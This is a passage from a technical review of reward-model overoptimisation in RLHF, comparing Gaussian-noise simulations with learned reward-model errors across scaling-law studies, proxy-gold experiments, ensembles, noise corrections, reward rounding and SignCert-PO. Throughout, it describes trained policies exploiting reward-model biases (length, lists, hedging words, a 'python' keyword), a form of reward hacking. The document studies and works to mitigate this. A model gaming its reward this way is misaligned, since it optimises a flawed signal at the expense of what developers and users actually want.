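*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the mechanism in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions. The reward model was accurate on the starting policy's actions, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with more weight on the kinds of actions the current policy takes brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stagnated. A reward model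 simulated with Gaussian noise of fixed σ is equally accurate wherever the policy goes, so the simulation would give no reason to retrain.

### What later experiments found

The 2022 values of α and β come from small GPT-3 models and one set of PPO settings, so they are unreliable for predicting a current training run. The general shape of the curve has proved more reliable.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data support a rise followed by a fall, but don't distinguish between these two formulas.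 Policies with less capacity, or a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer models and varied the amount of preference data. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, a policy wrote 600 responses, which formed 300 pairs. The gain in gold score was roughly proportional to

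√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. This law explained 97% to 99% of the variance, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the policy's responses, and it also held when the labels were noisy.

Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimisation to choosing among independent Gaussian variables with the help of noisy comparisons. This may sound like support for Gaussian reward noise, but the Gaussian variables in their theory are the *true* rewards. The policy's gain is limited because it knows nothing about responses that the data don't cover. They prove that the gain is at most

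σᵣ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

In the largest data set, treating each prompt's responses as separate gives 2pM = 600, so the second limit is log 601, or about 6.4 nats. Best-of-n reaches that limit at n ≈ 1,600. Further optimisation can't raise the bound, and doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by only 0.7 nats. If the noise were independent with constant σ, the gain would instead keep rising with the square root of K, however few comparisons there were. The law predicts where the gains run out, but not how far the true reward might fall afterwards, because it has no term for a decline.

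### Ten reward models made by flipping labels

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of the Gaussian model. They combined eight public preference data sets into 112,400 comparisons, set aside 7,052 for validation, and trained ten reward models on the rest. The models all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and differed in the share of training labels flipped at random.

Wen and colleagues used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the proxy ranked two responses in the same order as the gold model. They then optimised the same Llama model against the proxy on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, using either best-of-n with n up to 1,280 or PPO without a KL penalty. The outcome was the share of the possible gain in gold score that the policy achieved.

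| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Spearman) between accuracy and outcome | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Linear correlation (Pearson) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Values in the last row would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always produced the best policy, and 0.5 if its policy always came second. Accuracy is therefore informative but leaves a lot unexplained, particularly for PPO. Under the Gaussian model with a single noise level, accuracy would fully determine the outcome of best-of-n, so the rank correlation would be close to 1.

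The rank correlation for PPO is uncertain. In a separate comparison of KL penalties with the same reward models, it was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10. PPO without a penalty gave 0.61 in the other experiment, so the differences between penalty settings may not be meaningful.

### The predicted curve and its outliers

Wen and colleagues also compared their results with the ratio of gold score to proxy score predicted by independent Gaussian noise. By the closed form given earlier, this ratio should be 0.35 at 70% accuracy, 0.65 at 80% and 0.90 at 90%. Under best-of-n, the measured ratios for some pairs of models were far from the predicted curve. The researchers suggest that Goodhart effects other than the regressional one contributed.

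Some of these outliers could be due to normalisation, which Wen and colleagues applied to the scores before calculating the ratio. If they gave every model's scores the same variance, the Gaussian model predicts the square root of the values above, for example 0.81 instead of 0.65 at 80% accuracy. In that case, points between the two curves are not evidence against the Gaussian model.

Noise whose level varies between prompts could also produce outliers. Suppose one proxy ranks 75% of pairs correctly on every prompt, while another ranks 95% correctly on half of the prompts and 55% on the rest. Both average 75% accuracy, but with Gaussian errors, best-of-n achieves 71% of the possible gain using the first proxy and 57% using the second.

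There is evidence that the size of reward-model errors varies across prompts and responses. The outcome of best-of-n in mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with reward-model accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other kinds of prompt. The choice of responses in the accuracy test also mattered. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-n when the test paired a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, which moves the policy further, the best pairs were a very good response and a middling one. There would be less reason to expect these differences if the errors had the same σ everywhere.

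Another result is evidence against even a more flexible Gaussian model. If two reward models' scores are jointly Gaussian, selecting by model A achieves about the same share of the possible gain in B's score as selecting by B achieves in A's. Swapping the gold and proxy models should therefore change little. Wen and colleagues found no obvious symmetry of this kind, although accuracy is the same whichever model is treated as gold.

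### One gold model that fits and one that doesn't

Wen and colleagues plotted the gold score against d for two choices of gold model.

When the gold model was the one trained without flipped labels, its score hardly fell as best-of-n became stronger, whichever proxy was used for selection. Wen and colleagues conclude that regressional Goodhart dominated in this case. The result fits the Gaussian account, but it is weaker evidence than a straight-line rise would be. The account predicts that the gold score keeps rising, so a plateau would also contradict it.

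In the other case, the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Its score fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first case. Independent Gaussian noise can't produce such a fall at any σ, even if σ differs between prompts.

The second gold model had presumably learned some errors from the flipped labels, but the experiment treats its scores as correct. A proxy trained on cleaner labels might therefore appear to overoptimise even when it selects responses that a person would prefer. The fall does not necessarily mean that those proxies predicted human preferences poorly, but it does show that the choice of gold model can determine whether an experiment seems to confirm the Gaussian account.

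(The distances in these plots aren't comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because Wen and colleagues used logarithms to base 2. At n = 1,280, their formula gives a d of about 3.1, compared with 2.5 in nats.)

The experiment's 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they are far from independent. All ten models share a base model and most of their training labels, and probably many of their errors. Randomly flipped labels are also the kind of label error most favourable to the Gaussian account, because they have no pattern.

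Wen and colleagues also ran a few tests without flipped labels. They trained reward models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same data, and others on different amounts of data. Accuracy predicted the outcome of best-of-n much less well among the models that differed in their data than among those that differed in size. They also tested public reward models with best-of-32, using GPT-4o as the judge. More accurate models tended to give better results, but models with similar accuracy again gave different results.

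### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Accuracy does not measure the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses. The size of that gap does not affect best-of-n, which depends only on the ranking, but it can greatly affect policy-gradient training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* analyses this effect using reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across the current policy's responses to the same prompt.

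If all likely responses get nearly the same score, their advantages are close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes. The paper proves that the time needed for a given gain in true reward is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound. A second theorem covers a simplified policy that stores a separate parameter for every response. It shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks every response correctly, but fast with one that ranks almost all of them wrongly and gives a single good response a much higher score than the rest.

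In the experiments, Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, was trained for six passes over the prompts, with a public reward model as the true reward. The proxies differed in where their training pairs came from. All rewards were normalised to a common scale. The table shows five of the seven rewards.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
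| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% |
| Proxy trained half on the policy's responses | 0.56 | 64% |
| Proxy trained only on other responses | 0.31 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward with its scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed version of the true reward improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, though seven rewards is a small sample for comparing correlations.

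These results don't imply that adding noise would help, because independent noise raises the reward variance but not the average gradient. A policy can therefore still learn slowly from a noisy reward with high variance. The effect of compressing rewards may also be weaker in GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any compression that is uniform within a group.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. In experiments that trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. Representing a reward model by Gaussian noise would therefore require a different s for each policy and a separate adjustment for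 the scale of the scores.

### Benchmark scores and overoptimisation

Most developers know the accuracy of a reward model only from a public benchmark, and the design of the benchmark affects how much that figure reveals. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where they could use the correctness of the final answer as the true reward. For each reward model they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024, fitted the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues to both the proxy and the true reward, and calculated

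γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-reward curve.

Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of overoptimisation. A value of 0 means that the two curves coincide. This measure predicted the results of best-of-n and PPO well, explaining over 70% of the variance for PPO. But measuring γ takes over 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so they looked for a test that tracked it and needed fewer scored responses. The table shows how much of the variance in γ three of their 16 test designs explained, across two policies and two definitions of the true reward.

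| Correct responses | Wrong responses | Variance in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 1–3% |
| One, a person's solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 60–82% |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 84–94% |

RewardBench uses the first design for mathematics. The human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and the model-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well on this test by preferring short answers. Its accuracy would barely reflect its errors on long answers, and an experimenter who matched σ to that accuracy would add far too little noise.

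The name "degree of overoptimisation" is a little misleading, because γ can be large even if the true reward never falls. With Gaussian true rewards, independent Gaussian noise and a common scale, the proxy gain is 1 + s² times the true gain at every n, so γ is s² whether the experiment stops at n = 64 or n = 1,024. A reward model with 75% accuracy would then have a γ of 1 without any overoptimisation in the sense used here. A γ that grows with n would be evidence of errors that independent Gaussian noise can't represent.

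Kim and colleagues warn against designing benchmarks to match γ as closely as possible. One of their designs explained nearly 90% of the variance in γ and 74% of the variance in PPO results. Another tracked γ less closely but explained over 83% of the variance in PPO results. They attribute this to the training algorithm and its settings.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer benchmark, reports a similar result for PPO. Its scores could identify poor reward models, but all reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. A Gaussian simulation cannot represent this mismatch, because noise with a given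 σ has the same distribution whatever model the policy started from.

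## Do methods that withstand Gaussian noise also withstand reward-model error?

Success under Gaussian noise is weak evidence that a method will withstand the errors of a learned reward model, because most remedies remove only the kind of error they are designed for. These remedies include averaging several reward models, correcting for known error rates, rounding the reward to a few levels, and giving less weight to responses whose scores look unreliable.

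### Averaging several reward models

Suppose that m reward models have errors with the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ.

1. The variance of the sum of the errors is m variances of σ² plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ².
2. The mean is the sum divided by m, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by m².
3. This gives

variance of the mean error = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

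Averaging five reward models reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.2σ² if their errors are independent, but only to 0.6σ² if the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5. Adding more models never brings the variance below ρσ². Under the Gaussian model, best-of-n using a single reward model with s = 1 achieves 71% of the possible gain. Using the average of five such models raises this to 91% at ρ = 0 and 79% at ρ = 0.5.

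Making five proxies by adding separate noise to one trusted reward sets ρ, the correlation between their errors, to zero, which is the most favourable case for an ensemble. Adding some noise common to all five would correct the variance, but that noise would still be unrelated to the response's content. By contrast, the reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles shared a bias towards lists, which the policy could learn to exploit.

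Looking for responses on which the reward models disagree fails to reveal errors the models share, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. For m judges whose errors have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m if the judges have the same offset for each prompt. This and the variance of the mean error always add up to σ². With five judges, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 therefore halves the disagreement, from 0.8σ² to 0.4σ², and triples the variance of the mean error.

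No statistic computed from the judges' scores can separate an error that all the judges share from the true reward. Suppose five judges each give lists 2 points more than other responses. Lists may really be 2 points better, or all five judges may overrate them by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases. In general, adding any function of the response to the true reward and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged.

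The developer therefore needs an outside measure of quality. Comparing the judges with that measure adds the measure's own noise to every judge's apparent error, where it can't be distinguished from an error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. In a Gaussian simulation, this recovered the true variance of the mean error, 0.625, to within 0.002. With real models, independence is hard to check, and the two measures may disagree. The scores of two held-out judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

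Afrin and Shihab also bound the harm from best-of-n. If the mean error has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v, the selected response falls short of the best of the n responses by at most 2√(2v·log n) on average. Unlike a simulation with independent noise, the bound allows the error to depend on the true reward. However, it is very loose. In 120 simulated Gaussian settings, the actual shortfall never exceeded 12% of the bound. If the true reward is Gaussian with standard deviation τ, the bound does not guarantee any gain once √v exceeds τ/2. Five judges with σ = τ and ρ = 0.5 have a √v of 0.77τ, which is above that threshold.

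In a test with real judges, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems, and five judges scored them. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, but choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct one for only 10%. Using all five judges instead of one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also made the selected answers' scores less inflated, an effect much clearer than the gain in correct answers. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain mean.

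So averaging helps with real judges, but much less than it would if their errors were independent. Afrin and Shihab trained policies only in a pilot with three random seeds, which was too small to show a benefit or rule one out.

### Correcting for known error rates

Other methods keep a single verifier and try to correct for its mistakes. As before, the verifier rejects a share a of correct answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, and J = 1 − a − b. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections, which are easiest to follow with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1.

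The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with (r − b)/J. An accepted answer then gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct answers average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, so the corrected reward equals the true reward on average.

The forward correction multiplies the score function by a (here 0.2) for accepted answers and by a − 1 (here −0.8) for rejected ones. These weights average 0 for correct answers and −J for wrong ones. The policy therefore moves away from wrong answers on average, which is equivalent to moving towards correct ones because the score function averages to zero. This correction needs only a, which is often easier to estimate than b.

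Both corrections have a limited effect because random flips shorten the average gradient without changing its direction. The backward correction restores the gradient's length, and the forward one only adds a constant to the reward. GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel either change. Cai and colleagues note this and omit the normalisation from their corrected runs, so comparing these runs with ordinary GRPO tests the removal of normalisation as well as the correction.

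Under random flips with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training on clean rewards. Cai and colleagues then made the errors depend on the format of the answer. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. A given answer always received the same verdict. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

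This is a success against a systematic error, but the error was easy to withstand, because a correct answer in the worst format still received an average reward of 0.55, against 0.2 for a wrong one. Wrong answers therefore had a lower expected reward than correct ones, whatever the format. Neither correction can remove an exploitable error such as the "python" keyword, because both treat a wrong answer with the keyword like a correct one. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a bias remains when errors depend on features that the policy controls, and recommend making the verifier more reliable in that case.

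They also used a real rule-based checker, which mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, and had a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. The "appeals" column of the table gives results when the small model's verdicts changed the reward. The last column gives results when they instead used the rechecks to estimate a for the forward correction. All figures are average accuracy on the same six benchmarks.

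| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction improved on the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points, so its success carried over to a real verifier that errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. The language-model judge, which is more likely to accept wrong answers, did worse than the checker for every policy, but the comparison doesn't include a corrected version of the judge.

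### The same error rates, random and learned

*Noise-corrected GRPO* allows a more direct comparison. It also uses the backward correction, but then divides by an estimate of the standard deviation of the *true* rewards within the group. It calculates this estimate by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part added by the flips, which follows from a and b. A simpler version corrects the rewards for Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

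To measure a and b for a real reward model, the method converts the model's scores into binary verdicts and tests them on a fifth of the training problems, with half of the reference answers corrupted, for example by changing a number. One reward model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of correct ones. These rates are close to one of the paper's synthetic settings, so random errors can be compared with the reward model's errors on the same policies and problems. The table gives final accuracy on GSM8K with Dr.GRPO.

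| Policy | Source of errors | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random flips, b = 20%, a = 30% | 65.9 | 70.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reward model, b = 21.6%, a = 32.4% | 72.6 | 74.9 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random flips, b = 20%, a = 30% | 53.0 | 68.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Reward model, b = 21.6%, a = 32.4% | 64.0 | 68.5 | 4.5 |

With clean rewards, the two policies reached 74.3% and 65.7%. The correction helped in all four cases, but the random flips did far more damage than the reward model and made the correction look two to three times as valuable as it was with the reward model. The reward model's error rates during training may have been lower than the measured rates, because the policy's own answers differ from reference answers with altered numbers. If so, the simulation used error rates that were too high.

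Some of the gains may also be due to chance. Llama did better when trained on corrected rewards than on clean ones, although an ideal correction would at best reproduce the clean gradient with extra variance. *Noise-corrected GRPO* suggests that the correction acts as a regulariser. A comparison within ordinary GRPO gives a rough idea of how much results vary. One version corrected the rewards and then divided by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards, which in theory gives exactly the same advantages as no correction. With one reward model, its final accuracy was 72.8%, against 76.5% for the uncorrected run. Because the two algorithms are equivalent, this 3.7-point difference can only come from chance or implementation details, although the paper treats it as evidence that the correction also needs the adjusted standard deviation. The full correction's gains with GRPO were smaller,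 at 2.7 and 2.8 points.

On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the correction added 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for the other.

### Rounding the reward to a few levels

Reward models often give very different scores to equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* illustrates this with a request to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner. One popular reward model gave the men's singles champion −1.3 and one of the men's doubles champions −19.3, lower than the −18.8 it gave a player who had won nothing that year. Policy-gradient training uses such differences as if they reflected quality. The paper proposes replacing the scores with a few levels, so that answers of similar quality get the same reward.

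The theory assumes that the true reward has distinct levels a distance g apart and that the reward model adds an error to it. If the error is uniform between −g/2 and g/2, the scores of responses from different levels never overlap. The raw reward then ranks every better response above every worse one, but it still gives different scores to equally good responses. With two levels, a threshold halfway between them removes these differences and keeps the ranking correct.

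Gaussian errors are unbounded, so some responses end up on the wrong side of the threshold. For g = 2σ, the raw reward orders 92% of good–bad pairs correctly. After rounding, 71% are ordered correctly, 27% are tied and about 2.5% are reversed, but 73% of equally good pairs now get equal rewards. *Discretizing Reward Models* proves that rounding always raises the average of the share of good–bad pairs ordered correctly and the share of equally good pairs treated as equal, no matter how large a difference in raw reward one is willing to ignore.

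A higher average doesn't mean the policy learns faster, though. If the noise is independent, the gradient is less noisy when the expected gap between good and bad responses is large relative to the standard deviation of the error. In this example, that ratio is 2 for the raw reward. After rounding, good responses get a reward of 1 in 84% of cases and bad ones in 16%, which gives a gap of 0.68, a standard deviation of 0.37 and a ratio of 1.87. Rounding improves the ratio only if g is above about 2.4σ, where the raw reward already orders 95% of good–bad pairs correctly. In a test with heavier Gaussian noise, rounding would therefore look like a mistake.

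Its advantage is in handling systematic errors. If a feature adds less than half of g to the reward, it can't lift an otherwise typical bad response over the threshold, so the policy gains little by producing that feature. The policy receives any larger bonus in full. The paper's proofs describe the error as random, but according to a footnote it is really a learnable function of the response.

The practical version is not given the levels. It runs the reward model four times on each response, randomly switching off 2% of its units, and uses the spread of the four scores as a Gaussian standard deviation. It then groups responses whose rewards are probably close and replaces each score with the rank of its group. Averaging the four scores instead did not bring the scores of equally good responses closer together, because the differences came from the reward model's fixed biases rather than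 randomness between runs.

To test this on an exploitable error, the experimenters trained a reward model on comparisons of which 80% favoured following instructions and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw reward at first followed instructions better, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. A policy trained on the rounded reward hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions. Clipping extreme rewards worked well when only 10% of the comparisons favoured hedging but failed badly at 20%, so even testing a method on a systematic error may not predict how it will handle a stronger one.

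With four public reward models, two KL penalties and three benchmarks, rounding was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. The paper reports no significant losses, but each setting had only three runs. In one setting, a failed run lowered the average on a mathematics benchmark from 51.6 to 33.4, but the standard deviation of 28.3 was too large for the loss to count as significant. All these runs used learned reward models, so they show that rounding can help with real errors but don't test how well it handles added noise.

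### Discounting fragile updates

A remedy can also target the updates that a flawed reward gets wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes SignCert-PO, which estimates how easily a small change to the reward model would reverse the sign of a response's advantage. That sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely.

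1. The last layer of a reward model computes the score as w · h, where h lists the features of the response and w holds the layer's weights (plus a constant, which cancels below).
2. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage of response i is Aᵢ = w · (hᵢ − mean(h)).
3. Changing w by a vector of length δ changes Aᵢ by at most δ times the length of hᵢ − mean(h).
4. The smallest change that can reverse the sign is therefore Δᵢ = |Aᵢ| / ‖hᵢ − mean(h)‖.

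SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δᵢ. With ε = 0.05, a response with Δᵢ = 0.1 keeps half of its advantage. A response with Δᵢ = 0.025 gets a weight of −1, which reverses the sign of its advantage and so its effect on training. In practice, the method sets ε from each batch so that a chosen share of responses has negative weights.

Unlike independent noise, the assumed error is correlated across responses: a change in w affects all responses with similar features in the same way, as do the differences between the reward-model heads that Banerjee and colleagues trained. A method built for such errors needs features, which an exact checker doesn't have, so it doesn't fit the usual experiment of adding noise to a trusted verdict.

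Ono and colleagues tested this using learned proxies for the reward and a stronger judge as the true reward. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the policy's response to a reference response. The ensemble method uses three smaller reward models and lowers the reward where they disagree.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
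|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO beat ordinary Dr.GRPO in five of the six settings, with the largest gain for the smallest model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on summaries, a method that changes how the reward model is trained did better than SignCert-PO, at 78.3%. The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all four summary tasks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the ensemble's members were smaller and several results come from one run. Still, if the noise were independent, one would expect averaging three scores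 to clearly help.

During training with Dr.GRPO, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own summaries fell towards 50%, while with SignCert-PO it stayed at around 60%. Even at its best point, Dr.GRPO had a lower true reward than SignCert-PO reached at the end. However, with a very weak KL penalty, the true reward collapsed under both methods. The experimenters also chose every method's settings using the judge that supplied the final score, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't do.

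SignCert-PO can miss consistent errors, as disagreement between judges can, because it uses only information from the reward model. If the model strongly and consistently overrates lists, a response with a list can have a large advantage and a large Δᵢ, so the method treats the advantage as reliable. The results suggest that many harmful errors in these reward models were fragile, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this. The main experiments don't add noise to the reward, so they don't show whether SignCert-PO would also do well in a Gaussian test.

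### What a Gaussian robustness table can support

A paper's results under added Gaussian noise support a claim about random error. For example, with independent, zero-mean noise at s = 1, a method might keep 95% of the improvement it achieves without noise, using the same number of responses. That result is useful to someone whose judge gives varying scores to the same response, provided the paper reports when the noise was drawn and how it compares with the spread of rewards within a prompt.

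The same table can't show that a method prevents overoptimisation, because independent Gaussian noise doesn't cause any. This limits what we can conclude from the noise tests of Reward Partitioning and of Wang and colleagues' S-shaped reward curve, however small the reported losses.

The table also cannot show which of two methods is better to use with a learned reward model. Averaging does well under Gaussian noise, and rounding does poorly unless the noise is mild. But rounding did well against the planted preference for hedging, and averaging does not remove a preference that the models share. A claim of robustness to reward-model error would need at least one test in which the error recurs in responses with some feature that the policy can learn to produce.

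## Which simulations come closer to real reward-model error?

A proxy trained on a gold model's labels comes closest to real reward-model error, but it takes the most compute. The other simulations each reproduce only some properties of real errors.

| Simulation | What it reproduces | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips that depend on features | Labelling mistakes that cluster on certain comparisons | Training a reward model | Mistakes that always favour the same feature |
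| Smooth random error function | Similar errors on similar responses | Embedding every response | Errors that depend on the true reward |
| Heavy-tailed noise | Rare, very large errors | Almost none | Any pattern that a policy could learn |
| Error on a chosen trigger | An error that the policy can exploit | Almost none | Triggers that nobody thought of |
| Proxy trained on gold labels | Learned errors that can grow as the policy moves | Gold scores and a trained proxy | The gold model's own errors |

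### Flipping the labels of certain comparisons

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made labelling mistakes depend on what the labeller was comparing. Simulated robots learned to walk or run from a reward model trained on preferences between pairs of short movements. A simulated teacher labelled each pair correctly, and the experimenters then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels. Uniform noise flips every label with the same probability. The feature-dependent versions select the pairs:

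- Similarity noise flips pairs of movements that resemble each other.
- Magnitude noise depends on the forces at the robot's joints.
- Margin noise flips pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal scores.
- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with one of the other two.

(Taken literally, the formula for magnitude noise flips half of all labels, because the flip probabilities for a pair and for the same pair in reverse order add up to 1. The lower rates must come from a further selection step.)

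The table gives the average final return over five runs, where higher is better.

| Noise | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 | 575 | 102 |
| Similarity | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 | 443 | 89 |
| Magnitude | 905 | 271 | 642 | 114 | 568 | 107 |
| Margin | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 | 460 | 120 |
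| Similarity and margin | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0 | 326 | 91 |

At a 10% flip rate, 20 of the 24 combinations of task and non-uniform noise ended below uniform noise, and at 40%, 16 did. Many of the gaps are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, but the collapses on HalfCheetah are larger.

All these runs used RIME, an algorithm that detects wrong labels and removes or corrects them. RIME flags a label if it strongly contradicts the current reward model. A flipped label on a close pair never contradicts the model strongly, which helps explain why margin noise was often hard to filter out. In most settings, at least one algorithm without such a filter did better than RIME. So RIME's success against uniform flips did not reliably extend to flips with a pattern.

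These patterns still differ from the biases of real reward models, because flipping a label makes it wrong without making it favour a particular feature. Suppose the experimenter flips labels only for pairs in which exactly one response contains a list. If the response with the list is better in half of these pairs, half of the flips favour lists and half count against them, so the reward model doesn't learn to prefer lists. To plant that preference, the experimenter has to label the response with the list as better regardless of its quality.

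Li and colleagues also used real vision-language models as teachers, asking them to compare images. In a pole-balancing task, where returns closer to zero are better, the smallest model mislabelled 46% of comparisons. The policy trained on its labels reached a return of −201, against −2,237 with uniform flips at the same rate, because most of the mistakes were on similar-looking images. A larger model mislabelled only 7%, but its policy did worse than with uniform flips (−158 against −22). Uniform flips therefore overestimated the harm from the smallest model's errors and underestimated the harm from the larger model's, although the larger model had only one run.

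### A smooth random error function

Unlike independent Gaussian noise, real reward-model errors can be non-Gaussian and dependent across responses. A smooth random error function adds dependence by giving similar responses similar errors, but the error on each response is still Gaussian.

Such a function is called a Gaussian process. *Visual Prediction of Priors for Articulated Object Interaction* (2020) uses one to model the difference between a robot's true reward and a neural network's prediction of it. *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Machine Learning Predictions* (2026) models the true reward and a biased prediction of it jointly with one. Both papers use their Gaussian process to choose which option to try next, but the same approach can generate reward errors for policy training.

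To build one, take an embedding φ(y) of each response, which is a vector that a frozen language model computes from the text, and set

e(y) = σ · √(2/D) · Σ aⱼ · cos(ωⱼ · φ(y)/ℓ + bⱼ),

where the sum runs over D terms, say 1,000. Draw each aⱼ and each entry of the vector ωⱼ from a standard normal and each bⱼ uniformly between 0 and 2π, then keep them all fixed. The errors of two responses whose embeddings are a distance d apart have a correlation of about exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), which is 0.61 at d = ℓ and 0.14 at d = 2ℓ. With a very small ℓ, the function behaves like frozen independent noise. With a very large ℓ, it is nearly the same for every response and GRPO cancels it. The experimenter should therefore rescale the function so that the errors have the same variance within a prompt at every ℓ.

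This correlation is between the errors of similar responses. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a different one, between the error and the true reward.

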